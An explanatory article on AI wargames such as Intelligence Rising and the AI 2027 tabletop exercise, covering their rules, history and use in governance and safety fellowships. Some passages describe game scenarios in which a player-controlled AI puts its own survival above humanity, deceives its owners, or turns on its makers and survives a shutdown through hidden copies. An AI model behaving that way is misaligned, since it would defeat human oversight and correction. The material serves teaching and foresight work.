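# Wargames as a training method in AI governance and AI safety fellowships

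## What an AI wargame is and where the practice came from

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions in assigned roles and the situation changes in response. In an AI wargame, the situation is the development of artificial intelligence. One team might play the US government, another the Chinese government, and others companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. In a single afternoon, they might play through a decade or more in which AI systems become far more capable. The method is called a wargame because the armed forces developed it, but the game doesn't have to involve fighting, and players may spend a whole session bargaining over research staff and safety agreements.

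Some of these players are on fellowships. A fellowship in this field is a selective, time-limited programme that trains or mentors people who want to work in AI governance (the laws, company policies and international agreements that constrain how people build and use AI) or AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm). Fellows tend to be students, recent graduates or professionals changing career. Much of what they are preparing for has few precedents, so their teachers have few past cases to assign. Wargames let fellows act in a made-up case instead.

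Professional wargamers have never agreed on one definition of a wargame, as the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017). The ministry chose not to use an older NATO definition, roughly "a simulation of a military operation under specific rules", because it left out the players' decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's later *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines wargames around those decisions. Players must make choices, face an obstacle such as an opponent, scarce money or bad information, and then respond to the consequences. By this definition, a computer simulation in which software makes every choice is not a wargame, and neither is a discussion of an imaginary crisis in which nothing anyone proposes alters what comes next. The second exclusion matters for fellowships because such a discussion is much easier to organise than a game, and organisers can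 easily call either one a "tabletop exercise".

### The forms

The names for different kinds of wargame are somewhat confusing, because some describe how long a game lasts, some how many people play, and some how the organisers decide what happens. One game can have two or three of these names.

The simplest way to classify wargames is by length. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into decision games, tabletop exercises and multi-day games. A decision game takes an hour or two. Players read a prompt, say what they would do, and explain why. Their answers usually lead only to more discussion, so many decision games hardly count as wargames by NATO's test.

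A tabletop exercise is played through discussion, around a table or online, with light rules and usually within a day. One facilitator can often run the whole game. The best-documented AI wargame, Intelligence Rising, is a tabletop exercise. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute at the University of Cambridge, says in *Intelligence Rising* that the game usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the centre, conceived the game.

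Multi-day games can last more than a week and take months, sometimes over a year, to prepare. They need note-takers and often a "white cell", a group whose only job is to rule on outcomes. *Utopia or Oblivion?* (Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, 2023) describes one that Canada's Department of National Defence and Johns Hopkins University hosted from 25 March to 10 April 2021. Teams dealt with climate change, new weapons in the hands of non-state groups and shifting ideas of sovereignty, first in 2026 and then in a 2036 shaped by their earlier decisions. Tabletop games presumably suit fellowships better because few could spare two weeks for a single exercise.

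A megagame is larger than all of these, with several dozen players or more in many teams that negotiate at the same time. Wargame Developments (2019), a British society of hobby wargamers, puts the usual number at 50 to 150 and regards a hierarchy of players as the defining feature. A general in a megagame commands real people who argue with their orders, which is hard to reproduce with written rules. The hierarchy need not be military. A library guide from the College of Charleston describes teams that play governments, corporations and media organisations. No single facilitator can follow all this, so a control team shares the work. Its members apply fixed rules to some parts of play and steer the rest, sometimes by introducing a new event or piece of information midway, called an "inject", as Megagame Maker explains in *The Megagame Control Team (Part 1)*.

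Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' actions. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a range from rigid adjudication, in which rules and data settle every outcome, to free adjudication, in which an expert judges. Mixtures in between include games in which the players and adjudicators decide together. The Prussian army began with rigid adjudication in the 1820s but found the rulebooks slow, and by the 1870s its umpires were deciding from experience. Wargame Developments defends free adjudication by arguing that a good umpire can weigh one situation in all its detail, while a rule-writer has to anticipate every situation that might arise. The obvious objection is that outcomes then depend on the umpire's whims. This objection is stronger for AI games, because a facilitator deciding whether a team's superhuman AI system turns out to be safe has no record of past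 cases to consult, whereas Prussian umpires could draw on wars that they or their colleagues had fought.

### What a matrix game is

The matrix game is meant to spread that judgement among the participants. The American designer Chris Engle published it in 1992. He wanted a player to be able to act as an entire country, including its culture and self-image, without first having to quantify everything. In the procedure Wargame Developments describes, a player states an action, the result it should have, and up to three reasons why it should work. Someone acting for the United States might argue that American inspectors gain access to a Chinese data centre because Beijing wants relief from chip export controls, a neutral country has offered to supervise, and Chinese scientists have asked for the same arrangement. Others may challenge those reasons, and then the odds are estimated and the dice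 are thrown. Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame* adds that a compelling enough argument can succeed without a throw. Training magazine's *Use Matrix Games in Training* gives the ideal size as six to eight players plus a facilitator.

Accounts differ on who sets the odds. Wargame Developments says an umpire usually does, and sometimes the other players, while NATO Allied Command Transformation says the players set them by consensus. In all of these accounts, the game proceeds through argument.

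Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the term "matrix game" differently, for a game in which the adjudicator uses tables to score an action by the resources behind it, much as analysts do in formal decision-making outside games. This usage does not match the wargaming literature. Engle's matrix was a list of verbal cues, such as "ambush", "fatigue" and "morale", from which players built their arguments. So when Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe matrix games as the usual choice for tabletop exercises that need structured rules, they mean games with scoring tables, not debates. Intelligence Rising is not a matrix game in the ordinary sense, because its facilitator resolves the players' actions.

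### Training games and research games

Organisers run wargames to train the players or to do research by watching what they do. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College described these two purposes as giving commanders decision-making experience and giving them decision-making information. He advised designers to choose one as their main aim, and the UK Ministry of Defence still quotes this advice.

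Training games and research games can look identical to the players, but they differ in their preparation, analysis and choice of players. For a research game, NATO Allied Command Transformation wants a question, a plan for collecting and analysing data, at least one or two analysts for each team, and players who are qualified for their roles. It notes that some people think uninformed players produce fresh insights, but says there is little scientific evidence that they do. A training game for newcomers is meant for players who lack those qualifications. A fellow three weeks into the subject may be the right person to play the US national security adviser for practice, but their decisions may be poor evidence of what a real adviser would do.

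Many designers claim both aims for their games anyway. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) gives its game two primary purposes, to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore possible futures. Four years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game that is also useful for exploring futures, because players can attempt almost anything. Combining the aims is tempting because the decisions a dozen well-informed people make for practice also produce a story that someone can write down. The ministry also accepts that a game built for one purpose will probably have some benefit for the other.

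Steering a wargame to teach a lesson can make its results less reliable as evidence. Military umpires sometimes practise what the UK Ministry of Defence calls moderation, nudging results away from the extremes so that a session reaches its training objectives. The ministry warns that this can hide how badly a plan would fare with a little bad luck. The same problem can arise in AI games. If a facilitator lets a race between AI companies develop so that fellows can feel what one is like, they may learn a lot from it, but counting the race as a finding about how companies behave would be circular. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says the first function of Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, particularly to policy teams and students. It also lists studying how those audiences think about the subject. The game is better suited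 to providing that kind of evidence, about how players reason about the risks, than evidence about how large the risks are.

### From Prussia to Intelligence Rising

Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, devised the modern wargame in the 1820s. The chief of the general staff, von Müffling, saw a demonstration in 1824 and said, "This is not a game! This is training for war!" Other armies copied the game.

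Military writers often cite wargaming's successes, and the UK Ministry of Defence offers one for each purpose. In 1905 Major General Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British Army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The training example comes from the US Naval War College, where officers gamed a war with Japan so often between the world wars that, Admiral Nimitz later said, nothing in the real war surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. Both stories deserve some caution, because the ministry tells them in a handbook meant to revive wargaming, and it credits Grierson's game with helping to bring about the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France had already signed in 1904.

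According to Megagame Maker's *In the Beginning* (2017), the US military and the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, ran elaborate political and military games from the late 1950s to the 1980s to inform government policy. The UK Ministry of Defence is more critical of the period, saying that Cold War games became formulaic and narrow and that governments seldom released the findings. Some of the livelier ideas came from hobbyists and teachers. In April 1982 Paddy Griffith, a lecturer at the Sandhurst military academy and the founder of Wargame Developments, ran the first game called a megagame, a Vietnam wargame with about 30 players.

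AI entered wargaming through computer games as well as role-play. Avin worked on a modification of the strategy game Civilization V in which the player, as a world leader, can win by building a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, but risks ending the world if it is unsafe. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) dates the modification to 2017. In it, Avin surveys the ways people explore AI's future and finds video games too limited for experts and the public to imagine that future together. He argues that role-play could do this, but that realistic and engaging role-play games about AI were missing.

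Avin had already tried one in July 2017, when he visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford that studied long-term risks, and played out an AI future with two of its researchers, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. It "did not end well", according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Avin kept developing the exercise, later with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. For about two years it had almost no fixed rules. Players could choose their own roles and attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened as a result. Avin and colleagues counted over 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. They thought role-play suited the subject, citing the policy scholar Edward Parson, who recommends it where outcomes depend on several parties' interacting decisions, where the available options are unclear, and where large organisations may have to work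 together.

Free-form games had drawbacks for research and teaching. Every game was different, which made patterns hard to find, and much depended on the facilitator's own view of the world. In September 2019, a larger group held a five-day design sprint at the Oxford institute and produced the first structured version of Intelligence Rising. It had four set teams and a technology tree, a chart of AI capabilities in which reaching one makes others available. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk credits the added structure with making sessions more consistent and less dependent on an expert facilitator. The game moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over its development and use in 2022.

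From early on, many AI wargames were run for people learning the field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues review 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Seven were for university courses, six for training courses outside universities and six for student groups, compared with four for AI companies. In 15 of the 43, more than half the players were training to enter AI development or governance.

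The practice was still obscure outside these circles. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, called for an AI safety organisation to run such exercises with decision-makers in government and industry, and a commenter pointed out that at least two groups were already doing so. The practice gained wider attention in 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027* that April and runs its own tabletop exercise about the arrival of very advanced AI.

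## How a session is run

In both Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, about a dozen people play governments and AI companies for an afternoon while a facilitator tells them what their decisions have led to. The rules differ a good deal, which affects what players can learn. Intelligence Rising has the most structure. The facilitator decides more in the AI Futures exercise, and almost everything in a third game, The Endgame.

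### Intelligence Rising

The usual four teams are the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent, though Microsoft or Baidu sometimes replaces one of the companies. Most teams have two or three players. In the 2020 version that Avin and colleagues describe, each player also had a job, such as US secretary of defense or head of Tencent's AI lab, and received a sheet describing it.

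The slides that introduce players to the game, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, set out four to six rounds of about half an hour. Each round stands for two years, so a full game covers eight to twelve. In every round, each team chooses two "policy actions", anything from passing a law to blockading a port, and assigns its AI researchers to projects. At least one action must be public, but teams can keep the other secret and can also hide research. All teams commit to their choices before learning the others', and the facilitator then resolves them together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the limit of two actions creates an "attention economy". A government that uses both actions on Taiwan, for example, cannot use one on disinformation in that round.

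Each team has four scores: hard power (military strength), cyber power (hacking and defence against it), soft power (the ability to shape opinion, attract talent and get laws passed) and budget. Higher scores help a team's actions succeed, and successful actions can raise the scores.

Research moves a team along the technology tree, which has two lanes. One covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Basic research opens a level, and teams can then develop products and capabilities from it. On the first language level, inventing a general language model gives a team a published paper and one more unit of research talent. A product that continues a user's text adds a point to the team's budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. The designers drew up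 this tree in 2020, and the developments on its first level have since happened. The fourth and last level leads to two possible systems. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single system that pursues goals of its own. The other is "comprehensive AI services", a broad collection of AI services that together could transform society as much as AGI would.

New technologies also bring "concerns", such as disinformation or unemployment, which players can spend actions to address. If they don't, global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, tends to fall. Everyone loses if it reaches zero or if a team builds one of the two final systems without enough safety measures. A team wins by building one safely, or by keeping one of its four scores three points above the next highest for a full turn.

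The US team faces an election every two turns. The facilitator rolls dice and considers factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. If the presidency changes party, the same players must play the new president, who may not want to honour the old one's agreements. The Chinese team has no equivalent roll, so the rules give only the US government a regular chance of upheaval. This matters when interpreting Gruetzemacher and colleagues' report that China tends to act more consistently than the United States in their games.

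In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on research into how to govern the most advanced AI. It presumably helps players who can't think of a policy, a common problem for government teams, but it also makes the policies the designers included more likely to come up. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed their 43 sessions, they left out the games that used the tree, so the patterns they report come from games without it.

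### One turn, worked through

The example turn below follows the game's procedure, including the rule that a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die counts as a success, but the scores, rolls and rulings are invented. In the 2020 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. The example treats policy actions the same way, so a score of three gives three dice, and it assumes that one success is enough unless another team resists.

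The facilitator describes the state of the world and explains the rules. The teams then go to their "headquarters", a corner of the room or a private video call, and have ten minutes to plan. They can negotiate with one another before they commit to these choices:

| Team | First action (public) | Second action | AI talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Offer more visas to AI researchers | Public: warn China against blockading Taiwan | 1 on safety research |
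| Chinese government | Build chip factories | Secret: break into Alphabet's systems and copy its research | 1 on safety research |
| Alphabet | Open research hubs in Europe and Africa | Public: promise to publish its safety research | 4 on a general language model, in public |
| Tencent | Fund university scholarships | Secret: recruit Alphabet's researchers | 3 on a general language model, in secret |

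The facilitator begins with the language models. Each die succeeds a third of the time, so Alphabet, with four dice, has a 1 − (2/3)⁴ chance, or about 80%, of at least one success. It rolls 2, 5, 1 and 3 and succeeds, so it publishes a paper and gains a unit of talent. Tencent, with three dice, has a 70% chance but rolls 1, 4 and 4, and the facilitator privately tells the team that it has failed. The failure sets Tencent back only a little, because the facilitator rules that it can build on Alphabet's published result next turn. Neither government's safety project succeeds.

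China's break-in is harder because Alphabet can defend itself. China has a cyber score of three and Alphabet has two, so China rolls three dice and Alphabet rolls two. Each 5 or 6 is a success, and China needs more successes than Alphabet. Its chance is about 43%, compared with 70% if it were unopposed. China rolls 6, 5 and 2 and Alphabet rolls 5 and 1, so the break-in succeeds by two successes to one. The facilitator then chooses what China has stolen, in this case the plans for Alphabet's next research project, and tells only the Chinese team.

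The US team rolls two dice for the visa offer, which gives it a 56% chance of success. The dice come up 3 and 4, so the offer fails, and the facilitator says that Congress has blocked the bill. The research hubs, chip factories and scholarships go ahead without a roll and will bring benefits in later turns. The facilitator rules that Tencent fails to recruit anyone, because Alphabet's researchers want to stay at the lab that has just made a breakthrough. The American warning and Alphabet's promise become part of the story but don't change any scores.

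Finally, the new language model raises concern about disinformation. No team has spent an action addressing this, so the facilitator lowers global stability from 7 to 6. Two years have passed in the game. The facilitator narrates the public events, and the teams start planning again, with a US election due after their next turn.

Dice rolls determined whether Alphabet made its discovery, but the facilitator decided what China stole, whether a failed visa bill still let in a few researchers, and how much harm the disinformation did. Another facilitator could have decided all three differently with the same dice rolls.

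### Treaties and the last roll

Teams can sign a treaty to slow AI development or carry it out jointly, but they can still break it. In some games, the facilitator can run a "defection check" after a treaty is signed, asking each party in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. The facilitator also tells them how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the parties put into verification.

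Such treaties are fragile because they depend on every party complying. Suppose that four parties sign and that each independently complies with probability 0.8. The chance that all four comply is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so a violation is more likely than not even though each party is fairly trustworthy. If better verification raised each party's probability to 0.95, the chance of full compliance would be about 0.81.

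The result also depends on assuming that the four decisions are independent. Chinese companies in the game often act as one with their government. If both companies followed their governments, there would be only two decisions, and the chance of full compliance would be 0.64. Violations also differ in seriousness, since a team with few researchers could cheat without getting far. The 0.8 is only an assumption made for the calculation. In the game, each team chooses whether to comply, and it may cheat because it expects the others to.

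The last roll comes when a team is ready to deploy AGI or comprehensive AI services. Teams can prepare for it by researching the safety technologies on the tree, and the facilitator nearly always offers them the chance to delay. If they go ahead, each deploying team rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone. If two teams deployed systems that each had an 80% chance of being safe, both would be safe only 64% of the time. Teams usually still have to roll when everyone has kept a treaty, because the designers want to represent both the problem of governing AI well and the problem of making it technically safe.

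### The AI Futures exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise begins much later in the story. The version on the project's website, AI 2027, starts in April 2027. In the scenario, an American company has just built an AI that is better at programming than any human. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and can run its own copy. Meetup's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, a notice for a game in Munich, quotes the project's reason for starting there. The designers consider it the last moment in their scenario that comes close to a robust prediction, and they expect governments to consider extreme moves soon afterwards. A later version starts in January 2028, when the leading company has an AI that can do the work of a remote employee, according to Luma's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice for a session in Montreal.

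Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described a session he took part in. A dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI 2027 team. One played the US president, another played his chief of staff, and a single player represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. AI capabilities advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* while the players tried to achieve their characters' goals.

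Adler played the AI. Before he could plan, he had to roll dice for its alignment, meaning how closely its values matched those of humans. The result was bad for the humans, though not the worst possible. The AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival when that conflicted with what was right for humanity. It then became more capable each round, including at training stronger AI systems.

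Local groups have adapted the exercise. The Munich organisers used ten-minute turns, each representing one month, and offered roles including Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, the *New York Times* and an "ecosystem" of decentralised AI agents. They told participants to spend at least ten minutes on the *AI 2027* website beforehand.

Outsiders know less about the exact rules of this exercise than about those of Intelligence Rising. The team asked for help with an online version in *Help the AI 2027 Team Make an Online AGI Wargame*, and a commenter who wanted to take part complained that the website's summary had very little information about the mechanics.

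### The Endgame

The third design, The Endgame, is a megagame. D. Scott Phoenix tried it out in Berkeley with about 40 players, and a game designer who took part described it in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*. Teams of three played parties such as OpenAI, the US government and the Chinese government, as well as "Capital", "The Public" and "The AI". Over three rounds, players made deals and announced actions, and the game master (the facilitator) told them what happened. A commenter who had played it said it took an hour and a half, compared with more than six hours for an AI Futures game.

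The Endgame had no system of resources. Players acted by announcing what they had done, such as OpenAI releasing a new model or China launching cyberattacks on the United States. Phoenix trusted people to stay in character. The simple format made the game quick to teach, which he needed because he planned to present it to AI executives at a conference. It also left players unsure what they could do. The game designer couldn't tell whether building chip factories in the Texas desert would count as a whole action, or what would happen if an action caused an apocalypse.

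The teams also had unequal amounts to do. An earlier version had a European Union team, but Phoenix dropped it because its players were idle. The three people playing the public spent two rounds complaining, then launched some sort of coup against the US government, and the game ended before anyone resolved it. Players disagreed about whether the AI team was a conscious superintelligence or human criminals using powerful AI models.

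The game designer's proposed successor to The Endgame would ration five resources: chip manufacturing, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. This would make the game more like Intelligence Rising, but somewhat slower to play.

### What the rules build in

Strict limits on actions let players feel how scarce a leader's attention is, but they can also produce results that can be mistaken for findings about the real world. In Intelligence Rising, a government takes two policy actions in two years, and any government limited to that would look slow. The designers also say they built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. So when Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that governments in their games fall behind the technology, at least part of this comes from the rules. Real governments may well fall behind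 too, but the game is weak evidence for it.

Free actions let players try ideas that the designers never thought of. In the early, unstructured version of Intelligence Rising, the facilitators encouraged some boldness, and about one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought only 10% likely to happen in reality. But free actions also make a player's influence depend on their confidence and on what the facilitator will accept. In The Endgame, a team could in principle attempt ten things at once while a more cautious team attempted one, even though the cautious team might have been more realistic.

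The choice of teams has a similar effect. The designers of Intelligence Rising tried other teams in early games and found that teams unable to develop advanced AI or regulate it directly had little to do and hardly affected the outcome. They take this as some support for using only four teams. They may be right, but such teams would have little to do in any game whose main resource is AI research. The designers concede that they missed the importance of start-ups, which appear in the game only as outside shocks. The game designer who played The Endgame worried that having only two states makes conflict between them almost inevitable by design, and preferred several major powers whose alliances could shift.

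Dice make bad luck vivid, because a team can do everything right and still have its AI system fail the safety roll. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the game gave them more respect for chance. But the designers or the facilitator set the odds, so players learn nothing from a roll about how likely a catastrophe is in reality.

Deciding outcomes by judgement introduces its own bias. *Could a Single Rogue AI Destroy Humanity* describes a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027* in which an AI openly turned against its makers. The players got it shut down internationally, even unplugging the servers, but this took a few months and copies survived on a few computers. They "lost" because they largely agreed afterwards that the surviving AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else. That's a reasonable opinion, and the room included well-known AI thinkers and former officials. But the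 players had agreed to spend the day on a scenario about dangerous AI, and a different group could have called the same position a win.

Win conditions let players feel the temptation to race even when they believe racing is dangerous, but they also reward racing. A team in Intelligence Rising can win by getting far enough ahead in military or cyber power, and the designers acknowledge that states build up these powers partly to win. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) lists among the game's findings that companies tend to race and that governments sometimes use force when they fear they are behind. These findings are plausible, but racing and using force are also sensible ways to play under these rules.

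Removing the win conditions would avoid this problem, and the game designer who played The Endgame thought such a game would feel more "scientific". They still wanted some way to win, because a game without one would be less satisfying. They considered giving every team its own public goals, with everyone else losing if the AI achieved its goal. The AI Futures exercise does this in part, since players pursue their characters' goals as they understand them. That understanding depends on how well they know the people they are playing.

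In both of the longer games, the designers decide how fast AI improves, and both teams chose a fast pace. The designers of Intelligence Rising set it faster than their own median estimates so that players would leave thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected. They also wanted players to be able to draw on what they know, which is easier if transformative AI arrives within a decade, while the United States and China are still recognisable. The designers later found that the faster pace had matched reality better than their actual estimates had. This supports their choice, but players can't learn from the game whether AI will keep improving at that speed, because the game assumes that it will.

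The games also differ in pace. Half an hour of play covers two years in Intelligence Rising but only a few months in the AI Futures exercise. The AI Futures exercise lets players work through a single crisis almost week by week, with time to reconsider and make telephone calls. In Intelligence Rising, players see how an early decision about visas or chip factories turns out ten years later, but a crisis can start and end between two turns.

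Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising. Teams own it as a technology, and whether it is safe depends mostly on one dice roll at the end. This keeps attention on governments and companies, which suits people who expect to work in policy, but it leaves out the possibility that an AI system deceives its owners for years beforehand. In games where a person plays the AI, that player can act out the deception. When Adler played the AI, he experienced wanting something that the other players would stop him from getting, and they had to decide whether to trust him. He also pointed out that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be, so a win for the humans only shows that they could beat him. Having a single player also makes the AI more unified than it might be, since many copies of one model could be working for different people with different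 instructions.

People have proposed ways around this. The game designer would have the AI players start as spectators and gain powers as companies release better models, with the players' true abilities hidden from everyone else. A commenter suggested giving the AI role to a crowd of people online, who together could think faster than any team in the room. Either would make the AI more formidable, though the first also assumes that the AI will be hostile and catch people by surprise.

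### Hurried rulings

The commenter who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures game wanted to trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies. In both games, they felt that this was limited by how little time the game master had to improvise decisions.

Forty players in teams of three make about 13 teams, which produce about 39 sets of actions over three rounds. In a 90-minute game, the game master would have a little over two minutes for each set, even if the players needed no time to plan. Intelligence Rising is only slightly less rushed. If the teams plan for ten minutes of a half-hour round, the facilitator has 20 minutes to resolve eight policy actions and four research plans and then tell a coherent story about them.

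Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that ruling on players' actions in real time is hard because the subject covers speculative AI research, business strategy and relations between great powers, and because players can attempt anything. The three facilitators whose games they review also designed the game, and they admit to steering its stories both knowingly and unknowingly. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. They also differed in how they handled some important matters, including the nationalisation of companies and the safety of advanced AI.

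The designers accept these problems partly because only a person can respond to an action that nobody foresaw, and such actions are much of the point of the game. A longer game with more staff could be more accurate, but it would cost much more, and the designers doubt that even a large game could keep up with a subject that changes so fast. To limit the problems, the facilitators followed AI research closely from the start, shared lessons from their games, and moved much of the research system into fixed rules. When a US team tries to nationalise a company, for instance, the facilitator can require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's lawyers. However, three facilitators who regularly compare notes no longer judge independently.

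Playing in person helps a little. Facilitators found it easier to follow the whole story in a room than online, where teams hold parallel video calls and send many private messages. Players were also less distracted in person and tended to take more creative actions, which presumably means the facilitator has to improvise more.

For training, this defence is fairly convincing. A fellow who has to choose between two bad options with ten minutes left can get useful practice even if the facilitator misjudges what happens next. But practice at choosing doesn't teach the fellow what a choice would lead to. If a facilitator decides in thirty seconds that an export ban made China invade Taiwan, a player new to the subject may leave believing that export bans have this effect. That would be negative learning, which happens when a player learns something false because the game misrepresents the world.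 An experienced diplomat would probably dispute the ruling, but a newcomer may not know enough to question it.

### The debrief

The debrief is the designers' main chance to correct such mistakes. In the unstructured games that Avin and colleagues ran, it started as soon as play stopped. The facilitator first revealed whatever had been hidden, such as secret research or an undetected theft, so that players could see why their plans had failed. In the turn worked through above, Alphabet's players would learn only at this point that China had been reading their research plans.

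Each player then judges how well their character met its own goals, which may be quite different from how well the world did. The players discuss the final state of the world and any actions or developments that surprised them. They also record any disagreements with how other players chose their actions or how the facilitator resolved those actions. Avin and colleagues call this stage crucial because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge and helps players absorb what they have learned.

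Whether the debrief works depends on who is in the room and how much time is left. Players who know China's government or the chip industry well can tell the facilitator that a ruling was wrong, and everyone else can learn from the correction. A group of beginners may need the facilitator to point out which rulings were guesses. In a four-hour session of Intelligence Rising, four to six rounds take up two to three hours, which leaves one to two hours for the briefing, breaks, any overrunning negotiations and the debrief.

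## How fellowships use the games and what they hope to teach

A fellowship lasts for weeks or months, so its organisers can hold classes before and after a game and have much more time to correct a bad ruling than a facilitator has at the end of a single afternoon. The AI and National Security Convergence Fellowship in Washington, D.C., which was due to run from November 2025 to July 2026, has the most detailed public plan for combining games with classes.

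### The Convergence Fellowship

Two American nonprofits set up the fellowship: the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, and the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. According to MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, a repost of the call for applications, they wanted US citizens with roughly ten or more years of experience in fields such as diplomacy, defence, law or science, or in Congress. Knowledge of AI was useful but not required. Many AI safety fellows, by contrast, know a fair amount about AI and much less about how a government works.

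The fellowship was to open with a dinner on 12 November and a scenario exercise the next day. The first of six classes came four days later. The classes were held about once a month, and each lasted 90 minutes and included set readings, guest speakers and debates. A second scenario exercise was due on 7 May. On 16 July, the fellows would spend a day on two matrix games about escalating crises involving superintelligence and the military use of AI.

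Under this plan, the fellows would probably spend more time playing than in class. The six classes total nine hours. The organisers didn't say how long the scenario exercises would last, but if each took four hours, like a session of Intelligence Rising, and the day of matrix games took eight, the fellows would play for 16 hours.

The organisers wanted fellows to apply what they had learned in class to the exercises, but the opening exercise came before any classes. An early exercise can still show an experienced diplomat how little they know about AI, which may make them read more carefully. It also gives the organisers a baseline. If the same people reason better about a similar crisis in May, the classes may have helped, though people may also improve because they have played before. The organisers could only make this comparison if they wrote down what people decided and why, and the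 call doesn't mention any such record.

Matrix games, which proceed through argument, suit fellows with policy or legal experience. A former congressional aide can explain why a bill would stall, and an arms control lawyer can explain why a country would refuse an inspection. Their experience is less help in predicting what a superintelligence would do, since nobody has dealt with one. The game may still settle a guess about a superintelligence with the same kind of dice roll it uses for a well-informed argument about Congress.

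Neither organisation seems to have published an account of how the exercises went, so the call shows only what they planned. Their plan resembles how other national security programmes teach. CSIS's *2026 Strategy & Statecraft Fellowship* (2025), the prospectus for a general course in statecraft at a Washington think tank, describes a three-day summit with an extended wargame or simulation at the end, so that fellows can apply the programme's lessons. The Council also had experience of training security officials through exercises, while the Future of Life Institute brought the interest in AGI. The Convergence Fellowship may therefore draw more on national security teaching than on AI safety teaching.

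### How common the practice is

Fellowships in AI governance and safety mostly describe themselves as offering mentored research, reading and talks. ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, lists more than 30 events over eight weeks in a review of its 2023 summer programme, including sessions on forecasting, writing and self-care, but no games. ERA's *About the Fellowship*, which describes the ten-week programme starting in January 2027, doesn't mention games either.

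ERA's fellows may still have played a wargame. One of the 2023 sessions taught methods for thinking about the future, and its leaders came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the home of Intelligence Rising. They could have included a short role-play without mentioning it in the session's title.

The same caution applies to Talos, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy. Talos describes an eight-week reading group with guest speakers, followed by a week in Brussels. *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (Mason-Williams, 2025) describes weekly debates on topics such as computing power and geopolitics, and workshops in Brussels on how the EU makes policy and how to pitch a new policy, but mentions no game. Pitching a policy is also practice, but it becomes a wargame only if someone responds in a role and the response changes what the fellow has to do next.

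Other programmes have time for games alongside their main work. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London, where each fellow carries out a research project and meets a mentor every week. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, begins its fellowship with two weeks together in Washington and later holds weekly sessions on work in progress, according to its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Some of its former fellows have gone on to work at the AI Futures Project, which runs one of the best-known AI wargames.

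These programmes are too few to show how common the practice is, but they suggest why it varies. The two that advertise games prepare people for national security work, where they may have to advise on a crisis or negotiate. At ERA and Pivotal, fellows are expected to finish a piece of research. ERA found that its fellows wanted more time for research as the weeks went on, and a four-hour game would reduce that time.

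Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues review, 19 (44%) were for university courses, other training courses or student groups. Six of these were for training courses outside universities, the category closest to fellowships. Even if all six were for fellowships, that would be only about one game every eight months between September 2020 and July 2024.

The 15 games in which most players were training for the field overlap with these 19, because a game for a university course might have mostly trainees. Adding the two figures would count some games twice. The review covers only Intelligence Rising, and not every session of it, so it understates how many learners had played AI wargames by mid-2024, though nobody seems to know by how much.

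Other learners have played informal versions. After playing Intelligence Rising with members of several effective altruism groups, including one in Delft, a player wrote their own rules and posted them as *AGI development role-playing game*. This version has five rounds, and each group has goals, resources and weaknesses. Student groups can run games like this without telling anyone, so any list of official programmes will be incomplete.

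A count of fellowships that use wargames for training could also wrongly include the Frontier Security Institute, part of the Center for AI Safety. It runs wargames and has fellows, but most of them are established experts, who are more likely to design or test a game than to learn the field from one. 01net's *Frontier Security Institute Names Its First Class of Fellows* lists among them a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, a CIA analyst with 34 years' service and E. D. McGrady, a professional wargame designer.

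### Why playing might teach something

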